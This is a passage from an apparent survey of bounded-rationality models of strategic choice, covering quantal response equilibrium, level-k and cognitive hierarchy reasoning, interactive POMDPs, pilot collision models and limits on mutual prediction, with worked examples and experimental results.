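Suppose β is 0.85 and the starting probabilities are even. If the warehouse worker tosses a coin, he earns 4.5 points on average, with nothing to subtract for effort. If he always keeps to the lane, he earns 5 points, minus 0.82 for effort, which leaves 4.18. If he keeps to the lane 70% of the time, he earns 4.7 points on average, minus 0.10 for effort, which leaves 4.60. That is the best net result available to him, so on this account it makes sense for him to slip sometimes.

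The economist Christopher Sims developed a related theory, rational inattention, in which people can take in only limited information and choose what to attend to. *The Two Kinds of Free Energy and the Bayesian Revolution* (2020) presents the trade-off between payoff and processing effort as a model of Simon's bounded rationality. Simon's objection to models that optimise while accounting for the effort of searching applies here too, because solving the problem above exactly requires knowing the payoff of every action. The derivation is better read as a reason why a system that uses limited effort well might behave this way, whatever goes on inside it.

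### When everyone allows for everyone's noise

In a game, *V(a)* depends on what the others do. If they choose noisily, their noise changes the payoffs that a player can expect, and so changes that player's choices too. McKelvey and Palfrey (1995), in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*, built an equilibrium from this feedback. For each player *i*, with *p<sub>−i</sub>* standing for the others' probabilities, the logit version requires

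$$p_i(a) = \frac{e^{\beta V_i(a;\,p_{-i})}}{\sum_{b} e^{\beta V_i(b;\,p_{-i})}}$$

A set of probabilities that satisfies this equation for all players at once is a quantal response equilibrium, or QRE. It is a fixed point, meaning that putting the probabilities into the right-hand side returns them unchanged. Every player chooses noisily and has correct expectations about the others' noise. McKelvey and Palfrey proved that a QRE always exists, and that the logit version approaches Nash equilibrium as the noise disappears.

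Small errors can have large effects in the traveller's dilemma, a game in which two people each claim compensation for identical lost suitcases. Both receive the lower of the two claims, but whoever claimed less also gets a bonus and whoever claimed more pays a penalty. Perfectly rational players undercut each other down to the minimum claim. If the other player's claim is noisy, though, a very low claim gives up a lot of money for a small bonus, so both players have reason to claim more. According to *Regular Quantal Response Equilibrium* (Goeree, Holt and Palfrey, 2005), for some bonus and penalty sizes almost all claims in the logit equilibrium are near the top of the range, while the Nash equilibrium is at the bottom.

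### Matching pennies with a large prize

We can follow the calculation in a smaller game. Row chooses Up or Down while Column chooses Left or Right. Row wants to land on the diagonal, where one of Row's two payoffs is much larger than the other, and Column wants to avoid it. Each cell gives Row's payoff, then Column's.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 9, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Down | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

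Let *u* be the probability of Up and *l* the probability of Left. Up is worth 9*l* to Row and Down is worth 1 − *l*. Left is worth 1 − *u* to Column and Right is worth *u*. In Nash equilibrium both players must be indifferent between their two options, since otherwise one of them would stop mixing and the other would exploit it. Setting each player's two values equal gives *l* = 0.1 and *u* = 0.5.

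This prediction is odd because Row's prize of 9 affects only Column's behaviour. If the prize were 1, Row would still choose Up half the time. Most people in Row's place would presumably be drawn to the 9.

With noisy choice, the two conditions are

$$u = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(10l-1)}}, \qquad l = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(1-2u)}}$$

Set β to 1 and suppose that Column begins by tossing a coin. Up is then worth 4.5 to Row and Down 0.5, so Row chooses Up 98% of the time. Against that, Right is worth 0.98 to Column and Left only 0.02, so Column cuts Left to 28%. This makes Up less attractive, and Row eases off. Continuing in the same way gives:

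| Round | Row chooses Up | Column chooses Left |
|---|---|---|
| Start | | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.98 | 0.28 |
| 2 | 0.85 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 0.91 | 0.31 |
| 4 | 0.89 | 0.32 |
| 5 | 0.90 | 0.31 |
| Limit | 0.89 | 0.31 |

Column chooses Left three times as often as in Nash equilibrium, because picking the wrong side costs Column at most one point and a player with this β is careless about one point. Row takes advantage of the carelessness by going for the 9. Other values of β give other equilibria:

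| β | Up | Left |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.2 | 0.68 | 0.48 |
| 1 | 0.89 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 0.86 | 0.19 |
| 5 | 0.70 | 0.12 |
| Infinity | 0.50 | 0.10 |

QRE differs from a mix of Nash play and coin tossing. Row would choose Up half the time under either one, and so under any mix of the two, but under QRE the probability of Up rises and then falls again.

Going back and forth does not always find the equilibrium. At β = 2, Row's probability of playing Up ends up swinging forever between about 60% and nearly 100%, even though an equilibrium exists in between. Turocy (2016), in *Doing statistical game theory*, warns researchers against this method. He recommends starting at β = 0, where the solution is known, and following it as β rises in small steps. He puts the practical limit for estimating QRE this way at games with around 100 strategies in total, which are much smaller than those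 in most AI applications.

### What people do

The economist Jack Ochs had people play a version of this game with a prize of 4 instead of 9. Nash equilibrium there has Up at 0.50 and Left at 0.20. Turocy refitted the data, allowing a new β for each block of periods, and reproduced McKelvey and Palfrey's estimates:

| Periods | People: Up, Left | Best-fitting QRE: Up, Left | Estimated β |
|---|---|---|---|
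| 1–16 | 0.53, 0.37 | 0.62, 0.38 | 1.8 |
| 17–32 | 0.57, 0.39 | 0.61, 0.41 | 1.6 |
| 33–48 | 0.61, 0.30 | 0.61, 0.30 | 3.3 |
| 49–52 | 0.46, 0.29 | 0.50, 0.20 | Infinity |

(These values of β go with payoffs in 1982 US cents, so they are not comparable to the β of 1 above.)

QRE captures the main departure from Nash equilibrium, which is that Column chooses Left much more often than Nash predicts. It fits Row's choices less well. In the first block, it overstates how much the large prize attracts Row, and Nash equilibrium comes closer. In the short last block, people chose Up less than half the time, even though it paid better than Down on average. No value of β can produce that result, and the estimate of β goes to infinity.

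Goeree and colleagues give a more encouraging comparison in their 2018 paper, using the same β of 0.4 for two games. The first was a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does. Nobody cooperates in the Nash equilibrium and about a fifth of players do in the logit equilibrium. In the experiment, 20–25% cooperated. In the second game, two players earned money only if exactly one of them yielded, with 2 for the player who yielded and 6 for the other. Players yield 25% of the time in the symmetric Nash equilibrium and about 40% in the logit equilibrium. In the experiment, they yielded 37% of the time. Goeree and colleagues add that there is no general reason to expect a β from one experiment to work in another with different people and payments.

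Even in a single game, β is hard to estimate precisely. Turocy simulated 100 pairs of players who followed the logit equilibrium of Ochs's game exactly, with a β of 1.5, for 50 plays each. His estimates of β from those plays ranged from 0 to 5.2, and only half fell between about 1.05 and 1.9. An AI system's estimate after watching a partner for 50 rounds would be roughly as imprecise, and real partners don't follow the formula exactly.

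### Where the formula goes wrong

β depends on the scale of the payoffs. If an experimenter writes them in cents instead of dollars, every payoff is 100 times larger and β has to be 100 times smaller to give the same prediction. That much is bookkeeping, but the rule also implies that people take more care when the real stakes go up. Doubling all the payoffs in the matching-pennies game has the same effect as doubling β, so Left should fall from 31% to 19% while the Nash equilibrium stays put. McKelvey, Palfrey and Weber (2000), in *The Effects of Payoff Magnitude and Heterogeneity on Behavior in 2x2 Games*, tested this prediction in games of the same type and found little support for it. A version that allowed players to differ from one another fitted significantly better. A designer could make the scale irrelevant by dividing all payoffs by the largest difference between them, but that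 would imply that people are as careless with $1,000 as with $1.

Duplicated options also distort the predictions. Suppose the warehouse manager paints a second lane next to the first, just as good and safe. The worker's weights for lane and short cut were in the ratio 7 to 3. With two lanes they are 7 to 7 to 3, so the predicted share of short cuts drops from 30% to 18%, although nothing that matters to the worker has changed. The information-cost version can restore the 30% by splitting the original lane's starting probability between the two lanes. But the modeller then has to decide which options count as the same, which is not trivial for a robot that chooses among thousands of slightly different paths.

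The rule also assumes that errors are unbiased. It gives two equally good options a probability of one half each, and it never gives the worse of two options more than that. It therefore can't describe a worker who always underestimates the robot's speed, or the warned language-model agents in Ezaki and colleagues' road experiment, most of whom stayed on the slower road. At any positive β, an agent that correctly expected this split would have taken the faster road more often than not, and QRE doesn't allow for wrong beliefs about what the others will do.

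### Can the theory be wrong?

Those failures might belong only to the logit version of QRE. The general theory allows any random errors in the payoffs that average zero, though applications usually assume that the errors on different actions are independent and identically distributed. *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium* (Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok, 2007) proves that if a researcher drops either independence or identical distribution, a suitable choice of errors lets QRE fit any pattern of behaviour in any game, provided every action has some chance of being chosen. Such behaviour therefore cannot refute the theory without further assumptions about the errors.

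A simple example in Goeree and colleagues' 2005 paper shows that errors averaging zero can produce any choice frequency. One option pays 1 and another pays 2. The error on the better option is always zero. The error on the worse one is +2 with probability 0.9 and −18 with probability 0.1, which averages zero. The worse option therefore appears to pay 3 nine times out of ten, and the person takes it each time. Changing the 0.9 changes how often this happens.

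A good fit in one game is therefore uninformative, however often people play it, unless the researcher has restricted the errors in advance. Haile and colleagues didn't conclude that QRE is false or useless. They accept that the logit version can be restrictive, since varying its single parameter β produces only a curve of possible outcomes, but recommend checking how much it excludes in each game. It excludes rather little in a prisoner's dilemma, because every rate of cooperation below one half matches some value of β.

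Goeree and colleagues wrote their 2005 paper partly in reply to an earlier draft of this argument. They proposed restricting the choice rule directly and not the errors behind it. In a "regular" QRE:

- every action has some chance;
- probabilities change smoothly with payoffs;
- raising an action's expected payoff, with the others held fixed, makes that action more likely;
- actions with higher expected payoffs are more likely than actions with lower ones.

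These conditions limit what QRE can predict even without a specific formula. In the matching-pennies game with the prize of 9, the last condition alone requires the probability of Up to be at least 0.5 and that of Left to be between 0.1 and 0.5, which leaves a fifth of all possible combinations. In Ochs's version, people's average choices satisfied the equivalent limits in the first three blocks and violated them in the last. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey went further in 2018 and called the criticism irrelevant in practice, because nearly everyone who applies QRE assumes independent and identical errors, as economists routinely do when they study individual choices.

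This reply works against the charge that QRE can fit anything, but Haile and colleagues still have a point about comparisons between games. Predicting how behaviour will change when payoffs change requires the errors to stay the same, and the experiment on payoff size gives reason to doubt that they do. The restricted theory, with independent and identical errors, can at least fail a test. Haile and colleagues note that Goeree, Holt and Palfrey themselves rejected it in an asymmetric matching-pennies game and could fit the data only after adding risk aversion.

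Velez and Brown (2023) proved that restricting the errors and restricting the rule differ in the behaviour they can fit, even when the payoffs are fixed. In *Rank-dependent choice equilibrium*, Goeree, Holt and colleagues drop the specific formula and predict a set of outcomes instead of a single point. In practice, someone designing an AI system should settle on the rule and its β first, then test them on games that were not used in the estimate.

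### Choices that move together

Ordinary QRE also treats the players' randomness as independent. Once the probabilities are set, Row's slip on a given day doesn't depend on Column's. But real decision makers may respond to the same cue, such as a traffic light, a shared habit or a message they all read.

Game theory has long had a concept for this, correlated equilibrium. The altered warehouse game has two equilibria, "short aisle, keep to the lane" and "long aisle, cut across". If the robot and the worker each toss their own coin, they meet in the short aisle a quarter of the time. If a light instead signals one of the two outcomes at random, showing each of them their part, they never meet there, and neither can gain by ignoring the signal. Independent coin tosses can't produce this pattern, even if the coins are weighted.

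Zhao, Jain and Subramanian (2026), in *Correlated Quantal Response Equilibrium*, add error to this idea. Their model describes the probability ρ(*a*, *b*) of each combination of choices directly, where *a* is one player's suggested action and *b* is what the others do. For every action *a* and every alternative *a′*, it requires

$$\sum_{b} \rho(a,b)\,\big[u(a',b) - u(a,b)\big] \;\le\; \gamma_a$$

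The left side is what the player could gain on average by switching to *a′* whenever the suggestion is *a*, weighted by how often *a* is suggested. The right side, γ<sub>a</sub>, is the slack, the most such gain the player may forgo. In the original warehouse game, a worker who cuts across on 30% of trips and loses one point each time could gain 0.3 points per trip by stopping, so his slack for cutting across must be at least 0.3. "Suggestion" here describes choices that may depend on each other, and no light or mediator needs to exist.

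Many distributions usually meet these limits, and the model selects the one with the highest entropy, meaning the most evenly spread. This distribution is an exact correlated equilibrium when the slack is zero, and it makes every combination of actions equally likely when the slack is large enough. The logit rule can be derived in a similar way, as the most evenly spread choice that still earns a given expected payoff. Zhao and colleagues apply the same principle to the players jointly.

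They compared the two models on twelve two-player games in which each player has two actions. The human data came from an experiment by Selten and Chmura in which people played 200 periods with changing partners. The AI data were 201,600 single decisions by six older OpenAI models, from GPT-4o mini to GPT-5. The score is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of mismatch between predicted and observed frequencies, where zero is a perfect fit.

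| Who played | Cases | Correlated QRE | Ordinary QRE |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with people | 12 | 0.004 | 0.009 |
| AI with AI | 432 | 0.235 | 0.243 |
| People with AI (constructed) | 144 | 0.100 | 0.089 |

The correlated model fits people better on average, but it is clearly better in only four of the twelve games and clearly worse in one. It also has an unfair advantage because it can adjust four slacks in each game, more than the three independent numbers in the frequencies of four outcomes, while ordinary QRE has a single β. Zhao and colleagues fitted and scored both models on the same data, so these results don't show which one would predict new play better. In a fairer comparison, where the correlated model has one slack for everything, its mismatch on the human games is 0.007, still slightly better than ordinary QRE's.

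The AI results are weaker evidence for correlation. Each AI model chose separately, without any history, shared signal or information about which model it faced, so its choices could hardly be correlated with its opponent's. The 3% improvement probably comes from the extra slacks. In games with more actions, which also have more slacks, the correlated model did better in 111 of 147 pairings. It tended to do worse when play was very concentrated. In one three-action game, for example, pairs of GPT-5 models chose the only Nash equilibrium at least 98% of the time. Ordinary QRE can match this with a high β, while the correlated model still gives too much probability to other outcomes.

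For the cases that pair a person with an AI system, Zhao and colleagues multiplied the frequencies from the human experiment by those from the separate AI runs, so no person played against an AI system. Multiplying the frequencies makes the two players' choices independent, as ordinary QRE assumes, so ordinary QRE unsurprisingly fitted these cases better. We can learn little from these cases about how people and AI systems adjust to each other when they interact.

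The larger gap in the table is between people and AI models. Prediction error is higher for the AI models' play than for people's, by a factor of about 26 with ordinary QRE and almost 60 with the correlated version. "Mostly the better option, with some noise" describes these models' play much less well than it describes people's.

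## How many steps do people reason about each other, and where should a model stop?

Quantal response equilibrium lets people make mistakes when they choose, but requires them to predict one another's mistakes correctly. Players in level-k models instead choose the best response to what they expect, and go wrong because they stop too early when working out what the others will do.

### The guessing game

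In the best-known test, players each pick a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average wins a prize. Economists call this game the beauty contest because John Maynard Keynes compared the stock market to a newspaper competition in which readers tried to pick the faces other readers would find prettiest. The game's only Nash equilibrium is for everyone to choose 0. The average can't exceed 100, so no guess above 67 makes sense. If everybody sees that, no guess above 44 makes sense, and so on down to 0.

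Level-k reasoning starts from a player who doesn't think about the others at all. This level-0 player picks some number, on average 50. A level-1 player takes everyone else to be level 0 and guesses two-thirds of 50. A level-2 player takes everyone else to be level 1, and in general the guess at level *k* is

$$50 \times \left(\tfrac{2}{3}\right)^k$$

which gives 33, 22, 15, 10, 7 and so on towards 0.

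Nagel (1995), in *Unraveling in Guessing Games*, ran this game with 67 people in four groups. Nobody chose 0 in the first round. The average guess was 36.7, and almost half the guesses were close to 33 or 22. At most a tenth were at level 3 or deeper. When Nagel changed the multiplier for other groups, the median guess was 17 with one-half and 66 with four-thirds, where the level-1 guess is 67. So people were responding to the rules, not just naming a favourite number.

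Two-thirds of the average guess, 36.7, is about 24, so the level-2 players guessed close to the winning number, and anyone who had played the equilibrium would have lost. This makes it hard to infer people's reasoning ability from their guesses. A person who guesses 22 may be unable to think further, or may have worked out the equilibrium and concluded that the others hadn't.

The groups played four rounds and saw the results after each one. By the fourth round, the median guess had fallen to between 3 and 10, but people mostly took the same number of steps from a lower starting point. If we count steps from the previous round's average instead of from 50, the most common depth was 2 in every round. Nagel found that a simpler rule explained the changes better. Players who had guessed too high, relative to the last average, cut their next guess by a larger proportion, and players who had guessed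 too low did the opposite. About 73% of the changes fit this rule.

### Facing a mixture of players

Each level-k player holds the odd belief that everyone else is exactly one level lower, and this belief becomes less accurate at higher levels. A level-10 player, for example, guesses 0.9 and would lose badly to Nagel's groups.

Camerer, Ho and Chong (2004), in *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games*, let each player face a mixture of all the shallower types instead. They assume that the share of people who take *k* steps follows a Poisson distribution, whose only parameter is the average number of steps, τ:

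$$f(k) = \frac{e^{-\tau}\tau^k}{k!}$$

Their reason for this shape is that each extra step strains working memory more than the last. A player who takes *k* steps doesn't realise that anyone thinks as far or further, but judges the relative numbers of shallower players correctly. The believed share of players at step *h* is therefore

$$g_k(h) = \frac{f(h)}{\sum_{l=0}^{k-1} f(l)}$$

With τ at 1.5, the population is 22% step 0, 33% step 1, 25% step 2, 13% step 3 and 7% deeper. In the two-thirds game this gives:

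| Player | What the player thinks the others are | Expected average | Guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | all step 0 | 50 | 33.3 |
| Step 2 | 40% step 0, 60% step 1 | 40 | 26.7 |
| Step 3 | 28% step 0, 41% step 1, 31% step 2 | 35.9 | 23.9 |
| Step 4 | 24% step 0, 36% step 1, 27% step 2, 13% step 3 | 34.3 | 22.8 |

The guesses now level off at about 22.3 instead of falling toward 0, because even players who reason the most steps expect some others not to reason at all. That limit is two-thirds of 33.5, the average the model predicts for the whole group. Each further step makes a player's beliefs more accurate but changes the guess by less. Going from step 1 to step 2 moves the guess by 6.7, and going from step 3 to step 4 moves it by 1.1, so someone who finds thinking tiring has little reason to continue.

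Camerer and colleagues found that values of τ, the average number of reasoning steps, between 1 and 2 account for behaviour in nearly 100 games, and they suggest 1.5 as a default. The value varies with the players. In guessing games, they estimated 1.0 for a group of chief executives, 1.1 for a group of 80-year-olds, 3.0 for Caltech students and 3.7 for game theorists. In a version with an equilibrium of 72, quadrupling the payment roughly doubled the estimate, which suggests that people think further ahead when they have more to gain.

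### How much the stopping point matters

In some games one step is enough. Suppose each player chooses between a safe option that pays 0.4 and a joint project that pays 1 if everyone joins and 0 otherwise. With two players, a step-1 thinker expects the other to choose at random, so the project is worth 0.5 on average and the thinker joins. With three players, the chance that both others join is only a quarter, so the thinker plays safe. Deeper thinkers make the same choice in each case. With τ at 1.5, Camerer and colleagues' model predicts that 89% of people join in pairs and 89% play safe in threes. Experiments have also found that larger groups more often get stuck on the safe option. Once a thinker picks a strategy from a pure equilibrium (one in which nobody chooses at random), all deeper thinkers in this model pick it too, so a program using the model can stop there.

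In other games, the predicted move depends entirely on the depth of reasoning. In the matching-pennies game with the prize of 9, a level-1 or level-2 Row player chooses Up. Column players who foresee this choose Right, so Row chooses Down at levels 3 and 4, and Up again at levels 5 and 6. This cycle repeats indefinitely, so a robot that misjudged its partner's depth by two levels would always expect the wrong move.

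Mixing the levels removes the cycle. With τ at 1.5, every Row player at step 1 or above chooses Up, because the step-0 and step-1 Column players still choose Left often enough to make the payoff of 9 attractive. Overall, Row players choose Up 89% of the time and Column players choose Left 28% of the time. The logit equilibrium with β = 1 gave almost the same figures, 89% and 31%. The logit model attributes the behaviour to careless choice, whereas the mixed-level model attributes it to shallow prediction. It would be hard to distinguish the two with data from this game alone.

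### What does a player who doesn't think do?

Each level depends on the one below, so an error about level 0 affects them all. In the guessing game, if the level-0 average were 33 instead of 50, a guess of 22 would indicate one step of reasoning instead of two. Nagel varied the multiplier, which helps because the same starting point has to fit several games. Starting at 50 can explain the guesses in the four-thirds game, but starting at 100 and eliminating unreasonable guesses, as the equilibrium argument does, can't.

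Camerer and colleagues have level-0 players choose every action with equal probability. They call this "a placeholder assumption", and it may be a poor one in a real setting. In the altered warehouse game, the worker gets 6 for cutting across if the robot takes the long aisle. If the level-0 worker tosses a coin, a level-1 robot takes the long aisle, so a level-2 worker cuts across, and a level-3 robot takes the long aisle again. If the level-0 worker follows his training and keeps to the lane, the level-1 robot takes the short aisle, the level-2 worker keeps to the lane, and so on. Which of the two equilibria the players reach therefore depends on the designer's guess about the level-0 worker, and adding more steps of reasoning won't correct a wrong guess.

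### Machines that model other agents' beliefs

The guessing game ends after one choice, but a robot or software agent usually has to act repeatedly while learning from what it sees. Engineers often model this problem as a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. The agent can't see the true state of the world, so it keeps a probability for each possible state, updates the probabilities after every observation, and uses them to plan ahead. An ordinary POMDP treats other agents as part of the environment's noise.

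*A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings* (Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi, 2011) adds the other agents to the state. In its interactive POMDP, an agent assigns probabilities to the physical facts and to what the other agents believe, want and can do. A level-0 agent considers only the physical facts and treats the other agents as noise. A level-1 agent has beliefs about the facts and about level-0 agents, a level-2 agent also has beliefs about level-1 agents, and so on.

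One example is a game with two doors. An agent gains 10 points for opening the door with a prize behind it and loses 100 for opening the door with a tiger behind it. Listening for the tiger's growl uses up 1 point and reveals the correct side 85% of the time. A second agent plays alongside the first, and whenever either opens a door, the tiger is placed behind a random door, so earlier growls no longer show where it is. Each agent therefore needs to know whether the other has opened a door, but its only clue is a creak, which it can mishear.

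With one turn left, opening a door is at least as good as listening only if the agent is at least 90% sure where the tiger is, because 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 100 equals the −1 for listening. If we know nothing about the other agent's beliefs and treat every degree of confidence as equally likely, it will be that sure of the left side a tenth of the time and of the right side another tenth. In the noise model, the other agent therefore opens each door with probability 0.1 on every turn. A level-1 agent can predict better. In one case, after one round in which it heard a growl and no creak, it calculates a 97% probability that the other agent will keep listening, compared with 80% in the noise model.

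Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi compared the two approaches and found no difference with one turn to play. With two turns, the level-1 agent did better because it knew that the other agent would act differently on the last turn. With three, it also gained from tracking the other agent's beliefs.

The computation needed grows exponentially with the number of levels of reasoning. If an agent considers *M* possible models of the other at each level, planning at level *l* means solving on the order of *M<sup>l</sup>* ordinary POMDPs. Ten models per level means about 10 problems at level 1, 100 at level 2 and 1,000 at level 3, and even a single POMDP is hard to solve. *Monte Carlo Sampling Methods for Approximating Interactive POMDPs* (Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz, 2014) reduces the work by tracking a random sample of the possible beliefs, but it doesn't reduce the number of possible plans. Another method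 does, but *Interactive POMDP Lite* (2013) points out that the number of beliefs that method must handle grows exponentially with how far ahead the other agent plans.

The framework handles false beliefs and shallow reasoning well, but in its usual models the other agent chooses perfectly given its beliefs. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi note that a fuller description of that agent would include details such as processor speed and memory, which would improve the predictions but make the models even more complex.

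A less demanding approach is to learn the levels. In *Modelling Bounded Rationality in Multi-Agent Interactions by Generalized Recursive Reasoning*, Wen, Yang and Wang (2019) train agents by trial and error, and have each one work through several levels of "what would they do if I did this?" before it acts. In one version, each agent assumes that every opponent reasons one level below it. In the other, it assumes that opponents are spread over all the lower levels with Poisson weights, as in the cognitive hierarchy. They prove that the game among such agents has an equilibrium and that, under mild conditions, learning in simple two-player games is stable around it. They also report significant improvements over other opponent-modelling methods in simple games and in a task where agents have to spread out over several targets. These benchmarks test software agents, so they don't show how well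 the learned levels would match a person's.

### Pilots on a collision course

Larger airliners carry a system called TCAS, which warns of nearby aircraft and advises the pilot to climb or descend. Its designers modelled the pilot as waiting five seconds and then carrying out the manoeuvre exactly. *Game theoretic modeling of pilot behavior during mid-air encounters* (Lee and Wolpert, 2011) cites a study of the Boston area in which pilots did this in only 13% of cases. In 64% they moved in the right direction but too slowly or too gently, and in 23% they went the opposite way, perhaps sometimes because they were flying by sight.

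Lee and Wolpert treat the two pilots as players in a game. Each sees a blurred version of the situation plus the advice, and picks a vertical speed *a*. The pilot's payoff is

$$\alpha_1 \log(\delta + d) - \alpha_2\,|v - a| - \alpha_3\,|T - a|$$

where *d* is the closest distance between the aircraft, *v* the current vertical speed and *T* the advised one, and δ is a small constant. The weights α say how much the pilot cares about avoiding a collision (most), staying on course and obeying the system (least). This explains why a sensible pilot may ignore an alarm that is often false.

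The pilots in the model are limited in two ways. They reason only up to level 2, starting from a level-0 pilot who picks a speed at random from a wide range around the advice. They also consider only a few manoeuvres, drawn at random. Each pilot imagines how a few versions of the encounter would turn out for each manoeuvre and picks the manoeuvre that looks best. The choice is random if the pilot considers only one manoeuvre and becomes perfect with unlimited samples.

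If *N* pilots all reason at level *K*, the number of times the program has to run this procedure is

$$N\sum_{j=0}^{K-1}(N-1)^j$$

For two aircraft at level 2, the total is 4. For ten aircraft, it is 100 at level 2 and would be 910 at level 3. An extra level therefore adds the most computation in crowded airspace.

A designer can use the model to compare changes before building them. In the simulations, blurring the pilots' own view reduced the distance between aircraft much faster than blurring the TCAS sensors did, so better cockpit displays might help more than better sensors. But Lee and Wolpert chose the weights and the depth by hand, did not fit them to the Boston figures, and urge caution about the findings. Their work shows how a safety analysis can include pilots' limits, but it does not establish that real pilots think this way.

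*Predicting the behavior of interacting humans by fusing data from multiple sources* (Schlicht, Lee and colleagues, 2014), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, models two pilots who turn left or right to avoid each other. It stops earlier, at level 1 with random level-0 play, because going deeper "had little effect" on the predicted pair of decisions. The paper focuses instead on estimating how much each pilot cares about staying on course. Adding levels until the predictions stop changing is a sensible way to choose a depth, but it wouldn't work in matching pennies, where the predictions keep changing.

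### Why not model a perfect reasoner?

If a model has no bottom level and each player predicts a fully rational opponent, the reasoning may never end. Suppose two programs play matching pennies and each predicts the other by running the other's code. The first runs the second, which runs the first, and neither ever finishes. Even if both finished, they couldn't both have predicted a definite move correctly, because one wins if the pennies match and the other wins if they differ. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi compare this obstacle to the halting problem. Alan Turing proved that no program can determine for every program whether it will ever stop.

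Tossing coins seems to offer a way out. If both players choose at random with the equilibrium probabilities, each can predict those probabilities correctly. In 2001 the game theorists Dean Foster and Peyton Young proved that rational players can't in general learn to do this if they are unsure about each other's payoffs. In outline, the argument runs as follows:

1. Two players repeat matching pennies indefinitely. Before they start, small random amounts are added to their payoffs, and each player sees only his or her own.
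2. A rational player is willing to toss a coin only when the two options look exactly equally good. Because the added amounts can take any value in a continuous range, an exact tie has essentially no chance of occurring, so both players make definite choices.
3. If one of them learned to predict the other's choices, the other would keep losing. A loser who could predict equally well would see this coming and switch.
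4. At least one player therefore goes on predicting badly a good part of the time, whatever method of learning the two of them use.

Each player's attempt to act on a prediction changes what the other has to predict. The proof depends on the players being exactly rational. Foster and Young showed two years later that almost rational players who drop a theory of their opponent when it fails a statistical test can stay close to equilibrium most of the time. A little imperfection makes rational players easier to predict, because a player whose choices shift smoothly with the payoffs, as under the logit rule, can settle near 50–50 even when the payoffs aren't exactly tied.

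The game theorists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer had given a more hopeful result in 1993. Rational players do learn to predict each other if their starting beliefs contain a "grain of truth", meaning that they give some positive probability to the strategy the other really uses. It is hard to find beliefs that meet this condition for everyone. Suppose I believe that you choose Left with some fixed but unknown frequency. My best response is to watch you and adapt, so my own frequency isn't fixed. If you hold the same belief about me, our starting beliefs are both wrong. We could add adaptive strategies to our beliefs, but then the best responses change and may fall outside the larger set. Even the set of all strategies that a computer could carry out is not large enough, because no computer could carry out the best response to a belief that gives each of them some probability.

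In 2016, Jan Leike, Jessica Taylor and Benya Fallenstein constructed a set that does contain its own best responses. They used an imaginary device called a reflective oracle, which answers questions of the form "does this program output 1 with probability greater than *p*?", even about programs that consult the oracle. If the true probability is exactly *p*, the oracle may answer at random. Suppose a program queries the oracle about whether it will itself output 1 with probability greater than one half, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if the answer is no. Any definite answer would be wrong. But if the oracle answers yes half the time, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly one half, so the oracle is allowed to answer at random.

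Leike and colleagues' set includes every computable strategy as well as the best responses to beliefs over the set. They also proved that agents who pick one hypothesis at a time, in proportion to its probability, and act on it for a while will approach an approximate Nash equilibrium, even in an unknown environment. This is compatible with Foster and Young's result because Foster and Young draw the hidden payoffs from a continuous range, where no exact value has positive probability, while Leike and colleagues' agents give positive probability to each possibility on a countable list. No computer can run a reflective oracle. A program can approximate one more and more closely, but there is no general guarantee of how close it is at any given time. The construction therefore shows that mutually rational prediction is consistent, but it doesn't provide a method that robots could use.

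### Beliefs that take work

These results reflect an obstacle that Critch and Krueger described, which is that obeying probability theory takes computation. Whether the 10<sup>30</sup>th decimal digit of π is a 7 can be settled by calculation alone, so a reasoner with consistent beliefs must assign it a probability of 0 or 1. A reasoner without time to do the calculation would sensibly say 10%, which is an error under the theory. Predicting a computer program's next move can be the same kind of problem. If I have its code and inputs and it uses no randomness, I have all the facts and lack only the time to work out their consequences.

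Limited computation has no tidy theory, in large part because the expected-utility formula requires probabilities that depend on calculations a limited reasoner can't do.

Logical induction, introduced by Garrabrant and colleagues in 2016, is the main attempt to repair the theory. Their reasoner gives every mathematical statement a price between 0 and 1, as if a share in the statement would pay 1 if it were true. The prices must not let any trader whose strategy runs in polynomial time make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss. If the reasoner kept pricing "this digit is a 7" at 0.3 for digits it couldn't yet compute, a trader could make unlimited profits by selling those shares, so the prices have to move towards 0.1. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that such a reasoner exists as a program, that its prices become consistent in the limit, and that it learns to believe many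 true statements long before it can prove them.

These guarantees hold only in the long run, and the program they apply to is far too slow to use. They don't bound the time a particular statement takes or supply the upper limit on a system's abilities that Critch and Krueger wanted for human oversight.

### When to stop thinking, while others think too

Engineers have made more progress on the narrower question of when a program should stop calculating and act. Many planning programs have a usable answer at any moment and improve it with time. A single program can work out a good stopping rule in advance from records of how fast its answers improved on earlier problems. This avoids much of the effort of deciding how long to calculate, at least on similar problems.

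Alan Carlin and Shlomo Zilberstein extended this approach to several agents that each solve part of a larger problem. Say two robots each plan half of a delivery, and the result is only as good as the worse half. If the first robot's half scores 60 out of 100 and the second's scores 80, the first should keep planning, but the second is wasting time by continuing. Neither robot knows the other's score, so each has to decide whether to continue based on its own progress and a forecast of its partner's, while its partner decides in the same way.

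Carlin and Zilberstein call this decentralised monitoring. They treat it as a planning problem for a team, and consider both agents that can check only their own progress and agents that can accept a penalty to find out everyone's. Finding the best stopping rules for the whole team can take a lot of computation, so designers have to do it beforehand or settle for an approximation. Their agents also share a single goal, whereas competitors would have reason to hide their progress, or to act early so that the others had less time to think.

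## Which models predict people best, and do they hold in new situations?

In matching pennies with the large prize, a model of careless choice and a model of shallow reasoning predicted almost the same behaviour, so data from that game couldn't show which one a robot should use. A better test is how well each model predicts choices it wasn't fitted to.

### Scoring a model of behaviour

A researcher who adjusts a model until it matches a set of choices may only have captured chance patterns in them. Researchers therefore usually fit the model to part of the data and score it on the rest. In tenfold cross-validation, they do this ten times, holding out a different tenth each time, and average the scores. When they hold out single choices, the model has usually been fitted to other people's choices in the same game. To test it on new situations, they can hold out whole games, so that it must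 predict choices from the payoffs alone, as a robot would in an unfamiliar situation.

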